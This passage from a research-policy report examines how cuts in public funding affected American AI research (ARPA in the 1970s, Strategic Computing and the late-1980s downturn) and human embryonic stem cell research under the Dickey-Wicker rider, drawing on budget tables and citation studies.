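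ARPA's director told a House committee that the agency had already reviewed all its projects in late 1967 and early 1968 and pushed them towards military uses. He said the main effect of section 203 was to make ARPA write down why each project was relevant.

### ARPA asks for results

Lawrence Roberts became head of ARPA's computing office in 1969 and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. This made it easier for the Pentagon and Congress to question the spending. The National Research Council says the amendment added to the pressure, because Roberts and his successors had to justify AI by its immediate military use.

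The Lighthill report also prompted the Defense Department to set up a panel on ARPA's AI work, and the panel raised some of the same doubts. The National Research Council credits the two reviews with moving ARPA money out of robotics. But it also cites the AI researcher Saul Amarel, who maintained that the Lighthill report had no effect in the United States.

The sharpest change came under George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA, who became ARPA's director in January 1975. He had also worked in the Pentagon's research office. In an oral history for DARPA, he recalled that the Pentagon's two big concerns then were surface-to-air missiles and Soviet submarines. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, the turn towards practical products had begun under his predecessor, but Heilmeier pressed Licklider, who was back at ARPA by then, to explain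 how AI research helped defence.

In an email of 2 April 1975, known as the *Easter Message*, Licklider warned the researchers he funded that ARPA's leadership was increasingly devaluing basic research in favour of work on the department's immediate problems. Stanford had already started to adapt. In February, the Stanford AI Lab (1975) had thanked Licklider for detailed comments on its funding proposal and told him that its group leaders now understood what they had to do to get ARPA's support.

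Stanford understood the criteria but still did not win support for all its plans. *Reaction to Proposal*, a message sent to McCarthy in August 1975, warned that the laboratory was asking for considerably more than ARPA had budgeted. Headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, McCarthy's speciality, because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems". The sender was much happier with changes to the laboratory's work on computer vision.

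When Licklider left, Heilmeier replaced him with David Russell, an Army colonel, although earlier heads of the office had chosen their own successors. Telepolis argues that the amendment harmed ARPA long after Congress had softened it. Skinner describes Heilmeier more favourably, as someone who worked well with the leading AI researchers and mediated between them and the Pentagon.

The amendment probably contributed to the change, but it seems unlikely to have been the main cause. ARPA had begun its own review before the law passed, and Heilmeier arrived more than four years after Congress had relaxed the test. A director who liked basic research could have satisfied the weaker test without much trouble.

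### The end of the speech programme

The best-known AI programme that ARPA cancelled that decade was Speech Understanding Research. Roberts started it in 1971, after the amendment and against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee led by John Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC. He committed $3 million a year for five years. Roberts wanted a computer that could understand anyone speaking with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

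The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman. After five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But there was no full agreement at the start on how to test the systems, and some ARPA managers decided the programme had failed. ARPA declined to fund the second five-year phase that Roberts had planned. Licklider later said the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced an impressive enough device.

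The programme had also produced a statistical method that stayed in use long afterwards. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, built a speech recogniser that combined a dictionary of word sounds with estimates of how likely one word was to follow another. If a sound could be "two", "to" or "too", such a program can favour "to" after "want" without using any rules of grammar.

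In 1975 the Bakers moved to IBM, which continued its speech research after ARPA stopped. They founded a company, Dragon Systems, in 1982. DARPA began funding speech research again on a large scale in 1984 and gave Dragon its first contract two years later.

The gap in large-scale public funding therefore lasted about eight years, but it probably delayed useful speech recognition by much less. IBM filled part of the gap, and slow computers were a serious obstacle in any case. The Bakers' 1,000-word program at IBM took about an hour to decode one sentence. Dragon did not release a general dictation program for continuous speech until 1997, after desktop computers had become much faster.

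### What the laboratories lost, and what the NSF replaced

MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon kept most of their ARPA funding for AI. The National Research Council says this funding did not "cease or even diminish much", although ARPA wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. The universities mainly lost the freedom to choose their own problems. Carnegie Mellon also lost the planned second phase of the speech programme.

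SRI suffered more because it had committed heavily to robotics, which ARPA was ceasing to fund. It was also badly placed to absorb the loss. By the early 1960s, three-quarters of its revenue came from federal contracts, most of them military, and after 1970 it no longer belonged to a university.

The NSF was the obvious replacement. GAO noted that the NSF's budget request for fiscal year 1971 included extra money to continue good projects that the Defense Department and other agencies had dropped. The National Research Council says that several of the department's basic research programmes in computer science moved to the NSF because of the amendment. Some scientists with disqualified projects outside computing already had a civilian funder. The National Institutes of Health, for instance, also supported the scientist working on the Air Force's rabies vaccine.

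In AI, however, the NSF never took over from the military. In 1984 the Defense Department still provided 73 percent of the $44.1 million the federal government spent on basic AI research. All the civilian agencies together, including the NSF, provided $12 million. This is partly because ARPA kept funding AI research, so there was less to replace than the idea of an AI winter suggests. The National Research Council's yearly totals begin in 1984, too late to show how much ARPA cut in the 1970s or what fraction of that the NSF replaced.

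### Whether American AI slowed

Haigh argues that the first AI winter did not happen. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its annual growth rose from about 19 percent to about 23 percent in what people usually describe as the worst years of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978.

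Other evidence supports this conclusion. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national AI association in 1979. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s. This is weaker evidence, because books attacking AI also use the phrase.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse, since people do not usually join a group in growing numbers if its subject is dying. But membership measures interest more than research. A programmer at a bank could join SIGART to read its bulletin without ever doing an experiment. The bulletin described a field with a few prominent laboratories, many small groups, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. If most of the new members belonged to that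 last group, SIGART could triple while the amount of AI research hardly changed. Yearly counts of papers and doctoral theses at each laboratory would be a better test, and Haigh presents his own figures as only a first step. Membership also cannot show how much faster the field might have grown if ARPA had stayed as generous as before.

Haigh accepts that the prominent laboratories may have suffered. He suggests that the winter became part of the field's history because people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. But they also did much of the most important research. Of the nine invited papers at the 1977 conference, six came from McCarthy, Minsky, Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon and researchers who had trained with Simon or one of his students. The laboratories also had powerful computers that most other groups could not afford. A cut at four laboratories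 could therefore slow the most advanced work while hundreds of newcomers joined the field.

Yet these laboratories remained productive. Between 1972 and 1980, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that helped doctors diagnose blood infections and led to a wave of commercial systems in the 1980s. The speech programme produced the "blackboard", an influential way for separate parts of a program to share their results. The National Research Council concludes that ARPA's emphasis on practical use eventually led to more money for AI, though much of that increase came with the Strategic Computing programme after 1983.

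AI had also run into problems that more money might not have solved. During the 1970s, researchers found that many of its central tasks, including planning and learning, were "NP-complete" or worse, meaning that nobody knew a method that would reliably solve large cases in a reasonable time. Some of the disappointment at the leading laboratories would probably have come even with ARPA's full support. The case that funding cuts slowed research is strongest for robotics at SRI and formal reasoning at Stanford, where ARPA objected that the work had too little military value and few other funders could have paid for it on the same scale.

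## The end of Strategic Computing and the AI downturn of the late 1980s

In the 1980s American AI gained private funding as companies began to sell AI products and investors backed them. DARPA also started Strategic Computing, a ten-year, billion-dollar programme to build intelligent machines. By 1990 both DARPA and the investors had lost much of their enthusiasm. Unlike the fields in the earlier cases, which depended almost entirely on public money, AI could also lose private funding.

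### What DARPA wanted to build

The programme's founding plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". In their history of the same name, Roland and Shiman (2002) report that some of the plan's backers in Congress saw it as an answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers for AI.

DARPA drew the plan as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make faster computers possible. Those computers would run AI programs for vision, speech understanding and reasoning, and the programs would go into three military systems at the top. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", which would track threats and the aircraft's condition and advise the pilot. The Navy would get a battle management system to help its staff plan operations.

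Because DARPA started work on every level at once, the contractors at the top level had to begin with existing technology. The self-driving vehicle had particular trouble with vision. When its camera picked up only one edge of the road, one program turned the camera towards the missing edge while another steered the vehicle back towards the middle. Together they overcorrected one way and then the other until the vehicle ran off the road.

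The Navy's system worked much better. By 1987 it was finishing jobs in 90 minutes that usually took the Pacific Fleet's staff 15 hours. The pilot's associate had a successful early demonstration in 1988 and a final one in 1992, but no version entered service that decade.

### The budget and AI's share of it

DARPA had planned to spend $95 million on the programme in fiscal year 1985 and $150 million a year after that, but it never reached $150 million. The table compares, in millions of dollars, the programme's budget (mostly from Roland and Shiman) with the National Research Council's totals for federal AI research.

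| Fiscal year | Strategic Computing | Federal AI research without it | Federal AI research with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 57 | 106 |
| 1985 | 68 | 94 | 157 |
| 1986 | 104 | 136 | 252 |
| 1987 | 102 | 165 | 257 |
| 1988 | 132 | 159 | 274 |

The 1984 budget is the difference between the two totals. The 1986 budget leaves out $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University. By 1990 the programme was receiving less than $100 million a year.

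The last column overstates AI funding because the Council counted nearly the whole programme as AI. Strategic Computing's AI research received $19.8 million in 1986 and $22.9 million in 1987, about a fifth of the programme's budget. Much of the rest paid for chips, new kinds of computer and the military systems, although the teams building those systems also did some AI work.

The programme's first large cut came from an effort to reduce the deficit and had nothing to do with AI's merits. Congress passed a law in December 1985 that forced automatic spending cuts, and between January and July 1986 DARPA's computing offices lost 31 percent of that year's budget. Within Strategic Computing, most of the cuts fell on new computer designs, whose funding dropped from about $40 million to less than $25 million. AI research lost only $1.7 million and more than made it up the next year.

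### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The commercial boom rested largely on *expert systems*, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. A program for diagnosing cars might have one rule that if the engine will not turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is weak, and another that if a weak battery is more than five years old, it should be replaced. The program can work forwards from the symptoms to the advice, or start from the possible advice and ask the owner only for the facts that the rules require. But if the headlights are dim because they are dirty, it will give the wrong answer unless someone has written a rule for that. McCarthy called such systems "brittle".

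Writing the rules for an expert system was slow. The 475 rules in MYCIN, the Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, took 20 person-years to produce. Its designers had kept the rules separate from the code that applied them, so other people could remove the medical knowledge and add their own. Companies sold such programs, without the rules, as "shells". Some customers benefited greatly from expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, estimated in the mid-1980s that a system for choosing the right parts for each order was saving it $40 million a year.

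Many expert systems ran on *Lisp machines*, expensive computers with hardware designed to run the programming language Lisp. McCarthy invented Lisp in 1958 for handling lists of symbols, such as rules. The Good Science Project, a research-policy organisation, names Symbolics, Texas Instruments, Lisp Machines Inc. and Xerox as the four main manufacturers in 1983. DARPA planned to buy their machines for its researchers.

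By 1986 almost all the researchers had come to prefer general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems to Lisp machines. The workstations cost a third or a quarter as much, ran Lisp well enough and could do other work too. The market for Lisp machines then collapsed. This hurt the manufacturers but not necessarily AI research, since a laboratory could now buy three or four workstations for the price of one Lisp machine.

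Disappointing software did more harm to AI's reputation. DARPA had hired two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build an expert-system shell for almost any subject. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA's plan called for 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second. Both companies produced useful parts, but neither combined them into the product it had promised.

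Teknowledge's public and private backers also had conflicting demands. General Motors, a major investor, wanted software in C, which was more widely used than Lisp, but DARPA's second contract barred the company from using its funds to translate the product. Teknowledge converted the product without that money and merged with another firm in 1989. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led its DARPA work, later wrote with a colleague that this generation of technology had "no hope" of producing a robust, general, human-like intelligence.

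The size of the market at its peak is uncertain, and even later estimates disagree. The US Commerce Department put worldwide sales of AI systems at about $900 million in 1994, with two-thirds, or $600 million, in North America. A 1997 review that the National Research Council cites valued the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million, or 70 percent of all commercial AI there, which implies a North American total of only roughly $360 million. By either estimate, a substantial business survived the downturn.

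### Schwartz cuts the AI budget

In the autumn of 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took charge of DARPA's computing office. He thought AI was possible in principle but far from ready, because computers were still too slow and methods that worked on small problems failed on large ones. He did not think more money would solve these problems. "If you don't have the idea," he said, "you can't create it by a crash program."

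Schwartz had made a similar argument in an encyclopedia article that year. He wrote that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks and had revealed no general principles of intelligence. He also believed DARPA should look for technologies that were already advancing and help them along, because its budget was tiny compared with industry's. He compared this to a surfer waiting for a wave, and thought DARPA had been behaving like a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles towards it against the current.

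The office had spent $47 million on AI and robotics in 1987, counting both Strategic Computing and its ordinary research budget. By 1989 that had fallen by about a third, to below $31 million. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Schwartz also ended the self-driving vehicle project. Richard Fikes, who had led IntelliCorp's DARPA work, recalled that when Schwartz reviewed his contractors, each one stood alone at the far end of a hotel dining hall and had fifteen minutes or less to justify the money.

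The AI managers at DARPA opposed the cut. One of them, Robert Simpson, compiled a list of more than 80 AI systems that were in use or had reached the prototype stage, and said he could fund AI research for a decade for the price of one bomber. This did not persuade Schwartz, but it helped convince Craig Fields, a more senior DARPA official, to restore much of the basic AI budget for 1991. The deepest part of the cut therefore lasted only about two or three years.

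Some of the money went to *parallel computing*, in which many processors work on a problem at once. DARPA had originally wanted parallel computers for AI. Danny Hillis had designed DARPA's best-known parallel computer, the Connection Machine, for that purpose, with about 65,000 simple processors. But Stephen Squires, who ran the computer-design programme, became more interested in reaching a trillion calculations a second, a speed useful for scientific problems such as modelling the weather. Schwartz moved money from AI and the military systems into software for parallel computers.

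In 1990 a larger government initiative in high-performance computing began to replace Strategic Computing. DARPA had already stopped publishing annual reports on the older programme, whose budget line disappeared in 1993. DARPA never formally explained to Congress what had happened to the plan for machine intelligence.

### Which withdrawal came first, and which was larger

The commercial trouble began before Schwartz arrived. Researchers were abandoning Lisp machines by 1986, and in December of that year, almost a year before his arrival, an article in the trade magazine *Defense Electronics* said that the AI bandwagon had "developed a flat tire". Roland and Shiman attribute the change of mood partly to the Lisp machine collapse and partly to start-ups that could not deliver products as fast as their investors expected. The deficit cuts of 1986 came at about the same time, but they took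 too little from AI to have caused the commercial trouble.

However, the public and private withdrawals were linked. The National Research Council says that Strategic Computing had attracted much industry investment and venture capital to AI, and that the Lisp machine business was closely tied to the programme. DARPA helped create the boom and was an important customer. When its researchers asked for Sun workstations instead of Lisp machines, the change in government purchasing contributed to the collapse of the Lisp machine business before anyone at DARPA had decided to spend less on AI.

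The private withdrawal was probably larger as well. Schwartz cut about $16 million a year. Even on the smaller estimate of the expert-system market, $250 million, a 7 percent fall in sales would have matched that, and an entire type of computer had also lost its market. But a company may spend little of its sales revenue on research, while most of a DARPA grant goes directly to research. The loss of research funding may therefore have been split much more evenly between government and industry than the loss of revenue.

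Schwartz's $16 million cut was also small compared with other federal spending on AI. It equaled about a tenth of the $159 million that went to federal AI research outside Strategic Computing in 1988. That spending had grown at a continuous rate of roughly 26 percent a year since 1984. By the formula given earlier, a lasting cut of one-tenth would delay a field growing at that rate by about five months. The delay would be longer if growth had already stopped, and this spending did shrink slightly in 1988.

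Other agencies made up for some of the early losses. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by $8 million between 1987 and 1988, while spending by civilian agencies rose by $8.5 million, so the federal total stayed almost the same. The civilian agencies may not have been responding to DARPA, because their AI budgets had risen every year since 1984. Either way, a researcher who lost a DARPA grant in 1988 had a better chance of finding another public funder than one who lost a grant in the 1970s.

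### What continued, and who paid

Speech recognition did well during the downturn. Schwartz increased its budget because he could see measurable progress. In 1987 a DARPA-funded system at Carnegie Mellon, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, recognised continuous speech from any speaker. It was 95 percent accurate but took ten seconds to process each second of speech. By the end of Strategic Computing, researchers had systems that could handle 10,000 words, as the original plan had promised.

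These systems relied on the statistical approach that the Bakers had used in the 1970s, mainly the *hidden Markov model*, which calculates the sequence of speech sounds that most probably produced a recording. The computer could estimate the probabilities from recorded examples, so programmers did not have to write a rule for every accent. DARPA and the government's standards bureau tested every group on the same material each year. Methods that did well soon spread to the other groups, though critics thought the tests discouraged more original work.

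Private money for speech research was less steady, although IBM kept its group going for decades. The Bakers left IBM in 1979 for a speech company owned by Exxon, but Exxon gave up the business less than three years later. They then founded Dragon Systems, which survived on custom work, its own products and government contracts. In 1988 Dragon demonstrated a system for personal computers with an 8,000-word vocabulary, although users had to pause between words.

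Schwartz also started new programmes in machine learning and *neural networks*, which consist of many simple connected units. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections, so nobody has to supply the rules. DARPA was therefore beginning to fund the approach behind today's AI while it cut funding for expert systems. Companies were interested in it too. American patents on AI, expert systems and neural networks rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996, though some of this growth probably reflects looser rules on patenting algorithms. Private firms held most AI-related patents, led by IBM and Hitachi.

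Elsewhere, public money paid for early work that a company later took up. NASA supported research at Stanford on programs that estimated what a pilot or flight engineer was trying to do and displayed the right information. Some of the researchers moved to Microsoft, where in 1993 they began a project to calculate when a computer user probably needed help. That project became the basis of the assistant in Office 97.

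Expert systems remained in use. By 1992 customers could choose from 29 shells for IBM-type personal computers and 11 for the Macintosh, and by 1997 organisations were using more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems. Users often called them "knowledge-based systems" by then, because the old name had promised too much. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had roughly predicted this renaming in 1984, when he told a conference panel on the field's possible "dark ages" that everyone would hurriedly rename their projects if Strategic Computing failed and the start-ups collapsed.

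### A change of methods more than a lost decade

The evidence suggests that the field changed direction and may have slowed a little. Work on general-purpose expert systems shrank, and the Lisp machine industry nearly vanished. Speech recognition improved throughout the period, and research on learning from data gained new support. Work on self-driving vehicles continued even after Schwartz ended the Army project, because he raised the budget of NavLab, a smaller vehicle programme at Carnegie Mellon. By 2002 NavLab's vehicles were far better than any that existed in 1983, though they still could not do what DARPA had promised the Army.

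It is harder to say what AI would have achieved with its full budget. Some people involved in Strategic Computing blamed its failures on the 1986 cuts, which delayed the faster computers that the AI programs were supposed to use, but faster computers would not have supplied the rules that expert systems lacked. Hayes-Roth had a strong incentive to blame the budget but accepted that the technology could not have reached the goal. Schwartz seems to have been right about general-purpose expert systems, and he cut them after they had disappointed their customers.

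Mixed funding gave AI some protection, mainly because its funders had different interests. IBM wanted speech recognition whatever DARPA thought of expert systems, and NASA had its own reasons to study how pilots make decisions. Mixed funding helped much less where the funders had all backed the same idea. Investors had followed DARPA into expert systems, and the same disappointing products discouraged both. In the notation used earlier, *r* is negative if private investors leave along with the government, because total spending then falls by more than the public cut.

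Some of the money that seemed private came indirectly from the government. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, had revenue of $92 million in its best year, 1992. But commercial customers bought only about a tenth of the 125 machines it sold, and dependence on DARPA is one of several explanations for its bankruptcy in 1994. A government could considerably slow the work of such a company by no longer buying from it, without cutting any research grants. It would have far less influence over a company like IBM, which could fund speech research from its other business for as long as its managers believed in the research.

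## The Dickey-Wicker rider and research on human embryos

Since January 1996, a rider known as the Dickey-Wicker Amendment has barred the use of the main federal health budget for research that destroys human embryos. Companies, state governments and foreign laboratories could still pay for such research. Opponents had a moral objection, because obtaining embryonic stem cells normally destroys the embryo and many Americans regard that as taking a human life. The objection applied however useful the results might be, whereas DARPA cut its AI budget because a new manager doubted that the work was ready to succeed.

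### IVF without federal research money

This research had gone without federal money for years before the rider. In the 1970s, federal rules required an ethics board to review any proposal for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, before it could receive a federal grant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, the health department created the board in 1978, and in May of that year the board agreed to consider an IVF proposal that had already passed scientific review. Two months later Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England, and the department asked the board to look at IVF research as a whole. The board reported in May 1979 that the research was ethically acceptable and that the government could fund it.

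The department never acted on the report. It dissolved the board in 1980 and did not appoint another, so every IVF proposal needed the approval of a body that no longer existed. Until Congress removed the requirement in 1993, the department's inaction blocked federal funding as effectively as a rider would have, without needing to be renewed.

IVF spread anyway, because clinics could charge couples for treatment and so did not depend on research grants. By 2004 American clinics were storing an estimated 400,000 frozen embryos. Research probably fared worse than treatment, because clinics have less reason to study how an early embryo develops than how to get more patients pregnant. In 1993 a House committee complained that the lack of federal support had hampered research on infertility and left it to a private sector "without regulation or clear ethical or medical guidelines".

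The second part of that complaint points to a drawback of withdrawing money from a field that can support itself. A government that pays for research can attach conditions about consent and safety, and it loses this influence when it stops paying. Stem cell research later lacked federal regulation too, so in 2005 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, wrote voluntary guidelines for the field.

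### What the rider forbids

After Congress removed the old requirement, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a panel which embryo research it should fund. In September 1994 the panel recommended supporting work on embryos left over from fertility treatment and, in limited cases, creating embryos solely for research. President Clinton rejected funding the creation of embryos for research that December. NIH went ahead with guidelines for leftover embryos, but Republicans had just won control of Congress, and two of them, Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, wrote a rider that stopped the work.

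The rider became law with little debate. According to Kearl, in *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*, the House Appropriations Committee approved it, but the full House never voted on it separately. It was part of a bill to keep agencies running after two government shutdowns that winter. The House debated the whole bill for an hour on 25 January 1996. The Senate passed the bill the next day by 82 votes to 8, and Clinton signed it at once. To block the rider, he would have had to veto the agencies' funding too.

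The rider bars the bill's money from paying for "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes", or for research that destroys or discards embryos or knowingly exposes them to more risk than federal rules allow for a fetus in the womb. Its definition of an embryo covers organisms made by cloning as well as by fertilisation. The New Atlantis notes that Congress extended the definition in 1997 to organisms made from ordinary body cells, presumably because of Dolly, the cloned sheep.

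In principle the rider's supporters have to win again each year. In practice Congress has copied the text from one bill to the next, under majorities of both parties, and it is the opponents who would need to win a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* records that the rider is section 508 of the act for fiscal year 2026, and that the president and the committees of both houses had all proposed keeping it. (Dickey also gave his name to a separate rider on gun research.)

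### Using the cells and obtaining them

In November 1998, almost three years after Congress had refused to fund such research, James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin announced that it had isolated human embryonic stem cells, the discovery that founded the field. The cells came from five-day-old embryos left over from IVF, supplied by clinics that had grown without federal research money. Geron, a company that was also backing Gearhart's work at Johns Hopkins, helped pay for the research.

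Laboratories could keep the cells dividing for months or years as a *cell line*. Starting a new line from an embryo, called *derivation*, destroys the embryo, but one line can supply many laboratories. NIH asked the health department's lawyers whether it could fund work on lines that others had derived. In January 1999 the department's general counsel, Harriet Rabb, replied that it could. She reasoned that stem cells were not embryos under the rider because they could not develop into a human being, even inside a uterus. Federal money still could not pay for derivation.

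The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the president, objected to this distinction. It thought that deriving cells and studying them were too closely connected, scientifically and ethically, for the government to fund only one, and it asked for an exception to the rider so that NIH could fund both. Opponents of the research later concluded from the same premise that NIH should fund neither.

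In August 2000, NIH published guidelines based on Rabb's opinion and invited applications. It scheduled the first review meeting for April 2001, but the new Bush administration postponed the meeting to reconsider the policy. NIH had not awarded any grants by then.

### Bush's cut-off date

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the government would fund research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on lines that already existed. The field had never received federal money before. Bush's lawyers had concluded that such funding might violate the spirit of the rider but not its letter. Bush argued that the embryos behind the existing lines were already dead, and that a cut-off date gave nobody a reason to destroy more.

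NIH originally listed 78 eligible lines, but only 21 proved usable. Those 21, which scientists had made with 1990s techniques, were harder to work with and less genetically stable than newer lines. A researcher with private money could use the newer lines, but had to keep that work separate from anything the government paid for. This often meant spending some of the private money on a second laboratory and duplicate equipment.

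Whether Bush's policy withdrew funding depends on what it is compared with. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2010) reports that federal support for embryonic stem cell research rose from nothing to about $24 million in 2005, out of some $550 million for stem cells of all kinds. But the guidelines of August 2000 had no cut-off date and would have covered any line from a properly donated leftover embryo. Bush's critics compared his policy with those guidelines, and most attempts to measure its effect do the same. The rider barred federal funding for deriving new lines under either policy, so those attempts provide little evidence about the rider's effect.

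Congress voted in 2006 and 2007 to lift the cut-off, and Bush vetoed the bill both times. In March 2007 his own NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, told senators that he could not see how the research could keep its momentum with the existing lines.

### Obama's order and the lawsuit

President Obama revoked the 2001 policy on 9 March 2009, and Congress renewed the rider two days later. Under NIH's new guidelines, scientists could use federal money to study any line from an embryo left over after fertility treatment, if the donors had given proper consent. By January 2013 NIH had approved 200 lines.

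Spending rose much less than the number of lines did. NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in fiscal year 2008, the last full year of Bush's policy, and $123 million in 2011, 40 percent more. It spent another $63 million of temporary economic stimulus money in 2009 and 2010. The cut-off date had probably limited which cells researchers could study more than it limited how much money they got.

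Opponents then tried to use the rider to stop all of this spending. In *Sherley v. Sebelius*, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, two scientists who worked on adult stem cells, sued the government. An appeals court let them proceed because NIH's policy could divert grants from research like theirs. On 23 August 2010, Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that deriving the cells was an integral step in any embryonic stem cell research. He therefore read the rider as barring government funding for all such research, including the work Bush had allowed, and ordered NIH to stop funding it.

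NIH told its own scientists to halt eight projects immediately, though outside researchers could keep spending grants they had already received. The appeals court suspended the order on 9 September and later accepted the government's narrower reading of "research". In January 2013 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Federal funding stopped for 17 days, but its future was uncertain for more than two years.

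Private money did not look like a dependable substitute for government funding at the time. Scientific American's *A 1996 Federal Budget Amendment Darkens the Future* quoted Michael Werner, a lawyer who ran an industry alliance, as saying that investors watch such rulings to judge whether a technology is worth backing. In the late 1980s, public and private funders had withdrawn from expert systems at the same time.

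### Counting the papers that built on the discovery

Furman and colleagues estimated how far American research fell behind under the 2001 policy. They took 17 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells from a report that NIH published two months before Bush's announcement. For each year up to 2007, they counted the papers that cited these 17, separating those with an American author from those without. A citation is a rough sign that a scientist was building on the earlier work.

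The count alone could be misleading, because other countries were catching up with American science in many fields. Furman and colleagues therefore made the same count for about 50 founding papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a process by which cells switch off particular genes. Like stem cell research, RNAi was a field of cell biology that Americans pioneered and that had its breakthrough in 1998, but no funding restriction applied to it. RNAi also required different enough skills that stem cell researchers could not easily move into it.

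Suppose that 100 American and 100 foreign papers a year cited the stem cell discoveries before the policy, and that the foreign number later doubled to 200. If American RNAi research had kept pace with foreign RNAi research over the same years, we would expect 200 American stem cell papers too. If only 126 appeared, American output would be 37 percent below expectation, which was the average estimate for 2002 to 2007. The estimate was 41 percent when Furman and colleagues counted a paper as American only if its contact author worked in the United States.

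The table gives the estimates by year. The last two columns group papers by the contact author's institution, where "leading" means the 25 highest-ranked American research universities.

| Year | All papers with an American author | Leading universities | Other American institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2% above | 12% below | 9% below |
| 2001 | 51% below | 30% below | 59% below |
| 2002 | 48% below | 59% below | 57% below |
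| 2003 | 57% below | 59% below | 61% below |
| 2004 | 31% below | 13% below | 43% below |
| 2005 | 24% below | 17% below | 34% below |
| 2006 | 30% below | 17% below | 43% below |
| 2007 | 25% below | 1% below | 35% below |

The shortfalls were largest from 2001 to 2003. From 2004 on, the gap at the leading universities was too small to distinguish from chance, while other institutions remained about 35 to 43 percent behind. Interviews suggested that the leading universities had found private money more easily. But in the most prestigious journals, the leading universities' output in 2005 and 2006 was still more than 40 percent below expectation, though these estimates are imprecise.

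The timing makes it hard to blame the policy for the whole decline. American output was already down by half in 2001, although Bush did not announce the policy until August and a paper takes months to write and publish. Furman and colleagues say their data do not show that the policy caused the decline, and suggest that scientists may have expected restrictions. Part of the fall may also have been a delayed effect of the earlier refusal, if the papers of 2001 came from experiments in 1999 and 2000, when American laboratories had no federal money for this work.

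The result also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues used research on other stem cells, such as adult and mouse cells, the American shortfall after 2001 shrank to 11 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The smaller gap suggests that American stem cell research of every kind was declining relative to the rest of the world, perhaps because the controversy discouraged people from working on the whole subject, or for reasons unrelated to the policy. Furman and colleagues worried that some scientists might have switched from human embryonic cells to the other kinds, but switching would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look larger.

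Their paper was also a preliminary draft that relied on only 17 founding papers, and they warned that their calculations overstated the results' statistical significance.

### Counting the papers on the cells themselves

In a later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found hardly any loss. They searched a large database and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010. They compared each country's share of these with its share of nearly 14,000 papers on RNAi and 64,000 on other stem cells. They also sorted other countries into "flexible" ones, which allowed the research, and "constrained" ones, which mostly restricted it by law.

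| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells (1999–2010) | RNAi |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share was the same as in RNAi and higher than in other stem cell research. Vakili and colleagues conclude that the 2001 policy did not significantly affect the total amount of American research, apart from an early lag.

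The constrained countries, which included Germany, Japan, France and Italy, did much worse. Their share of embryonic stem cell papers was less than half their share of RNAi papers. This is some evidence that legal restrictions reduce research more than a refusal to pay for it. However, these countries differed from the United States in other ways, and the American government was still paying for some of the work.

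### Why the two studies disagree

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies give different weight to the early years. Furman and colleagues estimate the gap year by year and find that it was largest from 2001 to 2003. Vakili and colleagues report a single American share for the whole period, and only 42 of their 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. If Americans had written none of those 42, instead of about a third, their share of the total would have been less than one percentage point lower. Most of the papers appeared after American laboratories had found other funding, and some after Obama had lifted the restriction.

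They also counted different things. Furman and colleagues counted papers that cited Thomson's discovery. This covered a wider range of research, some of which never needed the forbidden lines, because a paper on mice or a review can cite the discovery without using human embryonic stem cells. Vakili and colleagues counted only research on the cells, but classed any paper with an American author as American, even if most of the team worked abroad. Almost 30 percent of American papers had a foreign co-author.

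Equal shares are also doubtful evidence that the United States lost nothing. Americans had pioneered embryonic stem cell research, so they arguably should have held more of the field than usual. The comparison with RNAi partly accounts for this, since Americans pioneered that too. But restrictions kept Germany, Japan and others from taking their usual part in embryonic stem cell research, which left more of the field to everyone else. In RNAi, Americans published 34 papers for every 37 from the flexible countries. At that ratio, the United States would have had about 42 percent of the papers in embryonic stem cell research. It had 34 percent, roughly a fifth less.

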